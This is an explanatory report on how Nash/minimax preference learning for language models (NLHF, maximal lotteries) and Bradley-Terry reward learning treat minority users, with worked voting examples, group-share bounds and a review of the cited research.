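# What minimax preference guarantees do and do not promise to minority users

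## What is an unbeaten policy, and who is a minority user?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will read them. Much of this second stage relies on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of response that people marked. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People disagree about what a good answer is, so any method that turns many people's comparisons into a single model needs a way to resolve their disagreements. One family of methods, prominent since 2023, looks for a model that no rival model beats in a majority comparison. Its proponents have recommended it as a better fit for a population with diverse preferences. Whether it is a better fit for people who are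 usually outvoted depends on exactly what "no rival beats it" means.

### What the comparisons record

A policy is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability for each possible response. A trained language model is a policy, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Annotators are the people whose comparisons of responses are used in training. In their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′ on a given prompt. If 60% of annotators prefer y, then P(y ≻ y′) = 0.6 and P(y′ ≻ y) = 0.4. Most of the methods in the survey take only these probabilities as input.

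That number doesn't show how much anyone cares or who was on which side. Halpern and colleagues point out that when each annotator supplies a single comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same data as one split evenly between people with strong and opposite preferences. The number also doesn't show whether the people who lost one comparison were the same people who lost the previous one.

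Standard RLHF uses the comparisons to fit one score per response, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats everyone's choices as noisy readings of a common scale. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, doesn't fit such a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure in two steps. Developers first fit a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts P(y ≻ y′), the probability that response y is preferred to y′. They then search for the equilibrium policy of a game whose payoffs come from that model.

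The game compares policies by win rate. The win rate of π against π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′, where both responses answer the same randomly drawn prompt.

### Why an unbeaten policy always exists

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. Often there is one, but there may be none even with only three people. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever colour a model always named,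 two of the three people would prefer the same other colour.

Randomising avoids this problem. A policy that outputs each colour a third of the time has an average win rate of exactly one half against a rival that always outputs red. When the policy outputs red, the tie counts as half a win. When it outputs blue it wins with probability one third, and when it outputs green it wins with probability two thirds. The average is also one half against blue, green or any mixture of the three colours.

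A policy is unbeaten if its win rate is at least one half against every rival. Munos and colleagues define the target of their training as

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

The minimax rule scores each policy by its result against the rival that does best against it, then selects the policy with the highest score. The minimum is taken over rival policies, and people affect the result only through the average inside P.

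The value of this game is one half. No policy can guarantee itself more, because its rival may be an exact copy, against which it wins half the time. That some policy can guarantee one half follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. In such a game, a player who must commit to a strategy first can secure just as much as one who commits second. A policy that commits second can secure one half by copying its rival, so some policy can secure one half even when it commits first, and that policy is unbeaten. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) calls this the Condorcet game and gives the same value. In papers that use margins (wins minus losses, from −1 to 1), the value is zero, which is the same result on another scale.

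If a Condorcet winner exists, the only unbeaten policy is to give that response every time, as Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). The mixture in the colour example therefore comes from the cycle, not from disagreement alone.

The guarantee can be weaker in real training for two reasons. First, the win rate is an average over prompts as well as people. If policies can answer each prompt independently of the others, the guarantee holds for every prompt, because otherwise a rival could win overall by copying the policy everywhere except where it loses. A neural network of limited size cannot do this, so its win rate may be at least one half only on average across prompts. Second, Munos and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the trained policy near a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, with the distance measured by Kullback-Leibler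 (KL) divergence. Their equilibrium is unbeaten in the penalised game, but its plain win rate is guaranteed to be at least one half only against rivals that stay at least as close to the reference as it does.

### From voting theory to language models

The idea is some sixty years old and has gone by several names. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, credit Peter Fishburn with proposing it in 1984 as maximal lotteries, a voting rule whose outcome is a probability distribution over candidates. They also note that Germain Kreweras had published a version in 1965 that considers only which candidate wins each pair, not the margin. Others rediscovered it in the 1990s. Dudík and colleagues reached it through dueling bandits, a machine learning problem in which a system such as a search engine learns only which of two options a user preferred. They named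 it the von Neumann winner. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, then applied it to the theory of RLHF and identified it with the maximal lotteries of the voting literature.

NLHF applied the concept to training language models. Munos and colleagues tested it on text summarisation, where their best variant won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF baseline, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large. They warn that this was not a fair test of the two approaches. At about the same time, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed self-play preference optimisation in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play against itself. It produces several attempts, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the others that it beats. They tested this on simulated control tasks,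 not on text.

Newer work extends these methods. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, train a policy against a population of opponents instead of one. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt an earlier method called Direct Nash Optimization and used it to raise the win rate of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on a standard benchmark. They acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee does not carry over to the practical procedure, which uses finite samples and filtered pairs. In their main runs, GPT-4o was the annotator and also judged the results, so "preference" there means one AI system's ratings, and no human majority or minority enters the data directly.

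Munos and colleagues claim that in some situations the unbeaten policy is "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than the RLHF solution. Their example has three responses and three types of people, each with a firm preference between two of the responses and otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second. When the types are nearly equal in number, RLHF settles on a single response, and a slight shift in the types' shares can make it jump to another. The unbeaten policy gives each response about a third of the probability and changes smoothly as the shares shift.

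The example is sound, but it is another cycle. If type 1 shrinks slightly below a third of users, the third response loses as much probability as type 1 loses in share, even though type 1 has no opinion about that response. The mixture therefore does not track group sizes in the way "diversity" suggests.

Swamy and colleagues go further, writing that their method will "never pick a solution that makes a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy". Their example is also a cycle, among three of four options. Wu and colleagues likewise claim that their multiplayer version covers diverse preferences better and gets better results with heterogeneous annotators.

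Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the same policy for nearly the opposite reason. They prove that NLHF without the penalty yields the maximal lottery, and they see it as an advantage that the model then gives the majority what it wants. For example, if three in five people like blue best, they think the model should say blue. The mathematics supports both descriptions, but in different cases. The unbeaten policy spreads its answers when majority preferences form a cycle, but always gives the same response when that response beats all the others. The promise that nobody will be consistently unhappy therefore doesn't hold in general, because a response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative is unbeaten even if the other 49% reliably dislike it.

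### Three ideas with similar names

Part of the confusion comes from the name "minimax". Swamy and colleagues call the unbeaten policy the Minimax Winner and cite Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1973) for it, alongside Kreweras and Fishburn. Tsai and colleagues repeat the citation. But voting theorists also use "minimax" for the Simpson-Kramer rule, a different rule that elects the single candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. It uses the formula above but does not allow randomising, so the value can fall below one half.

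Simpson-Kramer and the unbeaten policy can disagree completely. Suppose there are three equal groups of users. The first prefers response a to b and b to c, the second prefers b to c and c to a, and the third prefers c to a and a to b. In each group, 49% rank a fourth response, d, above all three, and the rest rank it last. Each of a, b and c gets only a third of the vote against one of the others, while d gets 49% against each of them, so Simpson-Kramer elects d. The unbeaten policy mixes a, b and c equally and never returns d, because d loses to all three.

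The word "Nash" causes a second mix-up. In NLHF, it refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash social welfare measures how well a group fares by multiplying its members' utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each person. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare is higher for the response that everyone values equally. NLHF does not use utilities.

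The most important confusion here is with maximin over persons, the principle familiar from John Rawls of making the worst-off as well off as possible. That principle also maximises a minimum, but the minimum is taken over people or groups of people. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the two criteria conflict in votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The maximal lottery over the chatbots put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest on average, and left a significant gap in performance for prompts in some languages.

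### Minority users and the 60-40 example

A minority user is someone whose preferences on the prompts in question are shared by less than half of the population being counted. The group need not have a demographic label; people who want blunt answers to medical questions can be a minority without knowing of one another. Membership depends on the prompt, so the same person may be in the majority on cookery and in the minority on religion. Minority users do not always lose. In the colour cycle, Ana, Bob and Carla are each a third of the population, so all three are minority users, and each gets a favourite colour a third of the time.

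"The population being counted" could mean annotators or users. P(y ≻ y′) describes annotators, but the model serves users. Halpern and colleagues list the step from sampled annotators to a broader population of users among the generalisations any such method has to make. If a group made up 60% of users but only 40% of annotators, a model that is unbeaten among annotators could still lose most comparisons among users. Perfectly representative annotators would remove this problem, but a group that is a minority of users would still be outvoted.

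One small case is enough to compare how different training methods treat such a group. A single prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population falls into two groups, in the same proportions among annotators and users:

| Share of people | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 40% | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

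The rankings come from a five-person example in Maura-Rivero and colleagues, where three people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. This report adds the utilities, which make B a fair second best for the larger group and the ideal answer for the smaller one, to whom A is worth nothing. Annotators never report these utilities. If they always choose the response they like better, then however many comparisons they make, the pooled data on this prompt will show only that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

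## How much does the guarantee secure for a group of a given size?

An unbeaten policy wins at least half of all comparisons against any rival, averaged over all users. Its win rate within a particular group can be lower than that average, and how much lower it can be depends on the group's size.

### The group-share bound

Take a group with share p of the population and fix some rival policy. Let g be the win rate inside the group, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn member prefers the unbeaten policy's response to the rival's. Let r be the same probability for everyone else. The overall win rate is the weighted average of the two, so the guarantee amounts to

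p·g + (1 − p)·r ≥ 1/2.

The group is worst off when everyone outside it always prefers the unbeaten policy, which makes r equal to 1. Putting that in and solving for g gives

g ≥ 1 − 1/(2p).

| Group's share of the population | Lowest win rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The guarantee protects a group of 49% of users no more than a group of 5%. Either group could prefer some rival policy's response in every comparison, on every prompt, and the policy would still be unbeaten overall.

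These floors can't be any higher, because some cases reach them exactly. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, x and y, and a group makes up 60 people in every 100. Fifty of the 60 prefer y. The other ten prefer x, and so do all 40 people outside the group. The responses tie at 50 votes each, so a policy that always gives x is unbeaten. Inside the group, it wins ten comparisons in 60 against y, which is the floor of 0.17. For a group of 40, suppose all 40 prefer y and the other 60 people prefer x. The unbeaten policy then always gives x, which wins no comparisons against y inside the group.

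The 60% group does so badly here only because its members disagree. If more than half of the population has the same favourite response, that response is the Condorcet winner and they always get it. The low floors for large groups therefore matter mainly for groups defined by language, age or country, whose members may want different things. A minority's floor is zero whether or not its members agree with each other, though they may still do well on prompts where they agree with most other people.

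### The 60-40 example

In the 60-40 example A is the Condorcet winner, so the unbeaten policy gives A every time.

The minimax policy cannot make even a small concession to the 40% who rank A last. If a policy gave B one time in ten and A otherwise, a rival that always gave A would tie nine comparisons in ten and win 60% of the rest. With ties counted as half a win, the rival's win rate would be 0.51, so it would beat the policy. The minimax policy therefore always gives the 40% their last choice. Among them, its win rate is zero against a rival that always gives B or one that always gives C.

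The exact split makes no difference until the smaller group grows past one half, when the policy switches entirely to B.

Defenders of the method have considered this case. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) analyze a profile with the same structure, in which five annotators split three against two, and conclude that NLHF collapses to a single response. They consider it a better response to collapse to than the one standard RLHF would choose, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. But their argument that NLHF can preserve minority preferences relies on a different kind of profile.

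### Judgments and users

The win rate averages over prompts as well as people, so it counts single judgments, each made by one person on one prompt. A user gives the model many prompts, and a policy can win most judgments overall while losing most of the judgments made by most users.

Voting theorists know this as Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) illustrates it with five voters and three independent yes/no issues. For a language model, take three prompts with two possible responses each, Y and N, and five users:

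| User | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Judgments won by a policy that always gives Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |

On each of the three prompts, three of the five users prefer Y, so the policy YYY is the only unbeaten one. It matches nine of the users' 15 judgments. But users 1, 2 and 3 each prefer the opposite policy, NNN, on two of the three prompts. If all five users voted between the two policies, each choosing the one they prefer on more prompts, NNN would win by three votes to two.

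If we count users instead of judgments, every fixed policy, including NNN, loses a vote to some other policy. Any policy with an N loses to the policy that replaces that N with a Y, because the two differ on one prompt and three users prefer Y there. The only policy without an N is YYY, and it loses to NNN.

The disappointed majority can be much larger than three in five. Without user 5, every prompt is a two-two tie. YYY is still unbeaten, though it is no longer the only unbeaten policy, and three of the four users prefer NNN on most prompts. A similar example with 101 prompts has 101 users who each want Y on 50 prompts and N on 51, with the Y preferences spread evenly across prompts, plus one user who always wants Y. Every prompt is tied 51 to 51, and the all-Y policy is unbeaten even though 101 of the 102 users prefer the all-N policy on most prompts.

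These cases need narrow majorities. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) gives the rule of three-fourths, a known result that the paradox cannot occur if the average majority across the issues is at least three quarters. If more than half of the users won less than half of their judgments, the overall average would be below three quarters even if everyone else won all of theirs. The average in the five-user example is 0.6. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), Laffond and Lainé found that the paradox also cannot occur if no two voters disagree on more than about 41% of the issues. The same work reports Deb and Kelsey's result that some pattern of opinions always produces the paradox unless the number of voters or the number of issues is small. A language model has many users and a great many prompts, so only the pattern of its users' opinions can prevent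 the paradox.

### The case that unbeaten policies preserve minority views

The best defence of NLHF on this point is the theoretical work of Liu and colleagues. They prove that, if no two responses are exactly tied, the unbeaten policy gives more than one response to the same prompt exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. One direction is easy to see. If always giving some response y is unbeaten, then y has at least half the vote against every alternative. Without ties that means more than half, so y is a Condorcet winner. When the policy does mix responses, it uses at least three. It could not mix only two, because one would beat the other, and always giving the winner would then beat the mixture.

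The question is then how often a Condorcet winner exists. Liu and colleagues answer it with the Luce model, which generates rankings at random. The model gives every response a positive weight. It draws a person's first choice with probability proportional to weight, then draws the second choice the same way from the remaining responses, and so on down the list. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

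Their result holds on several conditions. There are at least three annotators, and their number, m, stays fixed while the number of responses, n, grows. Each annotator draws a full ranking independently of the others. All the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, so that no response becomes infinitely better than another. Then the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

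n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. For three annotators this is n^(−1/2), so a hundredfold increase in the number of responses cuts the probability roughly tenfold. For five annotators the exponent is −2/3, and for any even number it is −1. The probability still goes to zero if some annotators, fewer than half, have arbitrary preferences that don't follow the model at all.

A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so this result looks like good news for anyone who wants varied answers. Liu and colleagues say it shows that it is possible to preserve minority preferences without a special term in the objective. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) trace a similar idea in political science to Miller (1983): majority cycles, which most theorists have treated as a defect of voting, protect minorities against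 a tyranny of the majority.

The weak point is the fixed number of annotators. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry form, and Liu and colleagues themselves prove that a population whose preferences have that form, with no tied pairs, always has a Condorcet winner. The large population from which the annotators are drawn therefore has no cycles, and the cycles appear because so few people are drawn from it.

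Suppose one response has weight 2 and a million others each have weight 1, so that each person prefers the first response to any given other with probability two thirds. Among 1,000 people drawn independently, the chance that the first response fails to win a majority against even one of the million is below one in a billion billion, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the tails of random sums). The theorem still holds here, because with 1,000 people the probability of a Condorcet winner does eventually fall as responses are added, but it starts falling only when there are far more than a million.

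Which regime fits a language model is open to argument. The number of possible responses is practically unlimited, but nobody would rank most of them first, and the bounded weights rule out responses that are arbitrarily bad compared with the best. Users number in the millions, but any one prompt may have very few annotators. If cycles among those annotators arise by chance, the resulting mixture reflects who happened to be on the panel. Liu and colleagues list the case where the numbers of responses and people grow together as an open problem. They also caution that annotators in practice rank only a few responses. For three responses, their simulation found cycles in only about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings.

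### How often does a Condorcet winner exist?

Elections offer the largest body of evidence from real people. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) tested a new voting rule on several large collections of ranked ballots and also counted Condorcet winners. Barbaro and Kurella derived rankings from surveys taken after national elections, in which respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) provides a broader collection that also treats sports results, such as Formula 1 races, as elections.

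| Data | Number of contests | Condorcet winner exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% | Todd and Volić |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% | Todd and Volić |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% | Todd and Volić |
| National elections in 59 countries | 253 | all but one, before weighting | Barbaro and Kurella |
| Small online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% | Todd and Volić |
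| Mixed collection | not given here | 86% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |
| City rankings within that collection | not given here | 37% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |

Among the national elections, only Peru's presidential election of 2011 showed a cycle, and it disappeared once Barbaro and Kurella weighted the survey to correct for under-represented voters. They suggest that political preferences are far from random because one or a few lines of conflict shape most people's rankings.

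Desai and Kalandrakis (2025) studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that the vast majority had no strict Condorcet winner among the parties, but every one of those elections had a weak winner, a party that no other party beats. A policy that always chooses such a party is unbeaten, so when ties are of this kind, a policy can mix but doesn't have to.

The online polls are closer to the situation that Liu and colleagues describe. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, compared with five candidates and about 70,000 voters in the US elections. More than a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner, although some of these must be ties because there were so few ballots. Something similar may happen when a handful of annotators compare many responses. The public elections seem a better guide for a large population choosing among a few clearly different answers,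 and they nearly always have a Condorcet winner.

There is less evidence about language models. The maximal lottery that Khalaf and colleagues computed from LMArena votes put all its weight on one chatbot, which fits the pattern in the elections. But those votes compare whole models across many prompts, and averaging could easily hide a cycle among responses to one prompt. Pooling people can also hide a cycle, as an invented example in their paper shows. English speakers agree that Model 1 is best, while Spanish speakers have preferences that form a cycle among three models, and a maximal lottery for Spanish speakers alone would give each model a third of the weight. If English speakers are 60% of the pool, Model 1 beats both others overall and gets all the weight, even though 80% of the Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1.

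Two other results show that cycles arise readily when quite different criteria each have a vote, but they don't show that people's preferences over responses often cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests preference models on datasets deliberately filled with cycles. It takes ratings of responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and uses a different quality for each comparison in the cycle, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and so on. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but the voters were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. People who weigh the same criteria differently may or may not produce cycles as readily.

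A direct test would have many people compare the same set of responses to the same prompt, and repeat this for many prompts. No such test seems to have been published. Ordinary training data can't easily supply one because it contains only scattered comparisons from a small number of annotators, as Halpern and colleagues note.

### Who gets into the mixture

Even if cycles turned out to be common, a minority would still need its preferred response to be in the mixture, and nothing ensures that.

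Suppose 80% of users split evenly among the rankings A > B > C > D, B > C > A > D and C > A > B > D. The other 20% put D first and don't care about the order of the rest. There is no Condorcet winner, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The unbeaten policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and never gives D, which loses to each of them by 80 to 20. The three larger blocs, each just under 27% of users, get their favourite a third of the time. The 20% never get theirs, and in every comparison they prefer a rival policy that always gives D. Someone who looked only at how varied the answers are would wrongly think the policy serves its diverse users well.

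Paraphrases can produce the same effect more simply. In the 60-40 example, suppose A is replaced with three wordings of the same answer, each of which the 60% still prefer to B and C. If majority preferences among the three wordings form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, but the policy mixes only among the wordings of A, and the 40% fare the same as before. As the number of possible responses grows, many of the new ones will be rewordings, so the scarcity of Condorcet winners is a poor measure of how well minorities fare.

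Liu and colleagues prove a general result that explains both cases. When no two responses tie, they fall into ordered tiers, where each response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. An unbeaten policy uses only responses from the top tier, but it can give some of those no probability. In their example, four responses form a single cycle, so each beats at least one other, yet the unbeaten policy gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero. They identify this as a problem for future methods to solve.

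Even when a response has a positive probability of being chosen, that probability may not match its support. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The 2022 school board election in Oakland's District 4, one of the rare public elections without a Condorcet winner, shows how large the mismatch can be. By the counts in Todd and Volić, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The maximal lottery would therefore choose Hutchinson with probability 0.62, Manigo with 0.33, and Resnick with 0.05, even though Resnick had the most first-choice votes of the three and Manigo had the fewest.

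### What training adds

So far the policy has been exactly unbeaten and the win rates exactly known. Neither is true of a trained model.

Training stops before the policy reaches the equilibrium, so its win rate may only be guaranteed to be at least 1/2 − ε. By the same algebra, the floor for a group of share p is then 1 − (1/2 + ε)/p. With ε = 0.05, the floor falls from 0.17 to 0.08 for a 60% group and to zero for a 55% group.

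The slack might also help a minority. In the 60-40 example, a policy that gave A and B half the time each would have a win rate of 0.45 against a rival that always gives A. A developer content with ε = 0.05 could accept it, and the smaller group would get its favourite half the time. But the objective does not favour that policy over one that always gives A, and further training would remove the concession. An approximate equilibrium also needs only a modest number of different responses, even when thousands are possible. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that a mixture of a limited number of candidates can come within any chosen distance of a maximal lottery. The number needed depends on that distance and not on how many candidates there are. If ε is now the shortfall in margin, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε².

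The KL penalty changes the outcome more. For the penalised game of Munos and colleagues, the equilibrium policy π satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where μ is the reference policy and τ is the weight of the penalty. Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with how often people prefer it to the policy's own output. Solving this for the 60-40 example with τ = 0.1 gives different results for different reference models:

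| Reference policy (A, B, C) | Trained policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 64%, 31%, 5% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 96%, 2%, 2% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 13%, 87%, under 1% |

With the same users and the same preferences, the smaller group can get its favourite anywhere from 2% to 87% of the time. In each case training multiplies the odds of A against B by between two and three, and the rest comes from the model before that training. A minority may therefore do well under a penalised policy because of the text the model first learned from. The penalised guarantee also leaves out rivals further from the reference, so in the first row the group-share bound doesn't apply to a rival that always gives A.

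The win rates come from a preference model, which estimates them from the available comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to a majority vote and discard the rest as noise. In the 60-40 example, this would turn 60% support for A into 100%. An exactly unbeaten policy would not change, because it already gives A all the time. But with the penalty and the even reference policy in the first row of the table, A's share would rise from 64% to about 99%, leaving B with about 1%.

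Even when developers keep the individual answers, a small group supplies few of them. If 5% of the annotators belong to a group and 1% of the prompts concern a topic, then 10,000 comparisons will include about five by that group on that topic. The preference model must then infer the group's views from other people's answers. Errors in those inferences would barely affect ordinary measures of accuracy, because leaving a 5% group out of the data altogether moves any win rate by at most five percentage points. Under an exactly unbeaten policy with two possible responses, leaving the group out changes the outcome only on prompts where everyone else is split more evenly than about 53 to 47, because a group this small can't tip the result on any others.

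## Does Bradley-Terry reward learning treat minorities better?

In the 60-40 example, the unbeaten policy always answers A, which the 40% rank last. Standard reward learning can produce a model from the same comparisons that answers B, the smaller group's favourite and the larger group's second choice. This apparent gain for the minority depends on how often C, which nobody ranks first, appears among the candidates annotators compare.

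### From comparisons to a policy

In the Bradley-Terry model, each response y has a score r(y), and the probability that a person prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Developers train a reward model so that its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice of y over z adds −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) to the training loss, and this term is large when the model scores z well above y.

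Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the policy towards high scores, minus a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy μ. If the policy can take any form, the best one is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

This has the same form as the formula for penalised NLHF, except that the score replaces the win rate against the policy's own output. When τ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score.

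Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so developers can put the policy's probabilities into the logistic loss and train on the comparisons directly. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that it therefore resolves disagreement between annotators in the same way.

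### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry reward learning ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s.

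The proof is short. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have any score, whatever the others have. Let D(z) be the share of sampled candidates that are z. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z),

where both sums run over all candidates z. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, with a comparison of y against itself counted as a tie. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). This f is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

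If the population's win rates have the Bradley-Terry form, the response with the highest score also wins every majority comparison, so reward learning and NLHF both select it. Their results can differ when no single scale can represent how people disagree.

### The 60-40 example again

With A, B and C sampled equally often, the scores are as follows (the fitted scores have no natural zero, so A's is set to 0):

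| Response | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.30 | −1.24 |

B ranks first. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. It gets this wrong because it has to fit three win rates with one scale, and everyone's preference for B over C raises B's score.

With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives B about 95% of the time. If the reference policy gave A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the trained policy would give B 54% of the time. As with NLHF, the outcome depends a good deal on the reference policy.

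The 40% benefit because they rank C between B and A. Comparisons with C show that they put A a long way below B, while the 60% put B just behind A. Borda scores pick up this difference in rank, which here happens to match the difference in utility. If C is rare among the candidates, the difference hardly shows. If c is C's share of the candidates, B's Borda score minus A's is

0.5c − 0.1,

however the rest divide between A and B. B therefore wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. With C deleted, A wins, because with two responses the Borda ranking is just the majority's. Reward learning and NLHF then make the same choice, and a group of 49% can lose every time under either.

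The size of the group matters too. If the smaller group's share is q and the rankings stay the same, B wins only when c is greater than 1 − 2q:

| Smaller group's share | Share of candidates that must be C for B to win |
|---|---|
| 45% | more than 10% |
| 40% | more than 20% |
| 30% | more than 40% |
| 20% | more than 60% |
| 10% | more than 80% |

With equal sampling, the group must be more than a third of the population to get its favourite. The size of a group below one half affects the result of reward learning, but not the unbeaten policy. Even so, a group of 10% in this example would need an implausible set of candidates to get its favourite.

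### A defect or a merit?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want the model to follow the majority, so they regard the choice of B as a failure. They also object that adding or removing C, which nobody wants, changes the choice between A and B even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

They tested both methods on this example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They used copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and a single prompt asking for its favourite colour. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two different colours and one simulated person at random and recorded that person's choice. They trained one copy as the reward model and a second against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a third with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method, which took its win rates directly from the dataset. Neither run had a KL penalty.

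| Simulated population | Reward learning | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours, 60-40 split | Red, probability near 1 | Blue, probability near 1 |
| Same people, green removed | Blue, probability near 1 | Blue, probability near 1 |
| Three colours in a majority cycle | Green, probability 1 | About a third each |

The results confirm that the training procedures can reach the outcomes the theory predicts when there are only three possible answers and the simulated people never make mistakes, but they can't show how often the two methods would produce different outcomes on real data. The cycle is the only case here where self-play clearly treats minorities better. The three colours have equal Borda scores, so small chance differences in training decide which one the reward-trained model always gives, and two of the three groups never get their favourite.

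Others see the choice of B as a merit. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses, so a compromise can beat a response that a narrow majority likes best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) presents this tendency both as a way to favour consensus and as a risk that an intense majority counts for too little. Critics add that Borda can favour bland answers.

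For the 40%, broad acceptability is clearly the better criterion in this case, but other minorities can lose by it, because a compromise between the two main groups may not be acceptable to a third. Suppose that a tenth of the population, all from the larger group, prefer A to C and C to B. With equal sampling, B's Borda score falls from 0.63 to 0.60 but still beats A's 0.57. Reward learning therefore gives this tenth their last choice, while the unbeaten policy would give them their favourite.

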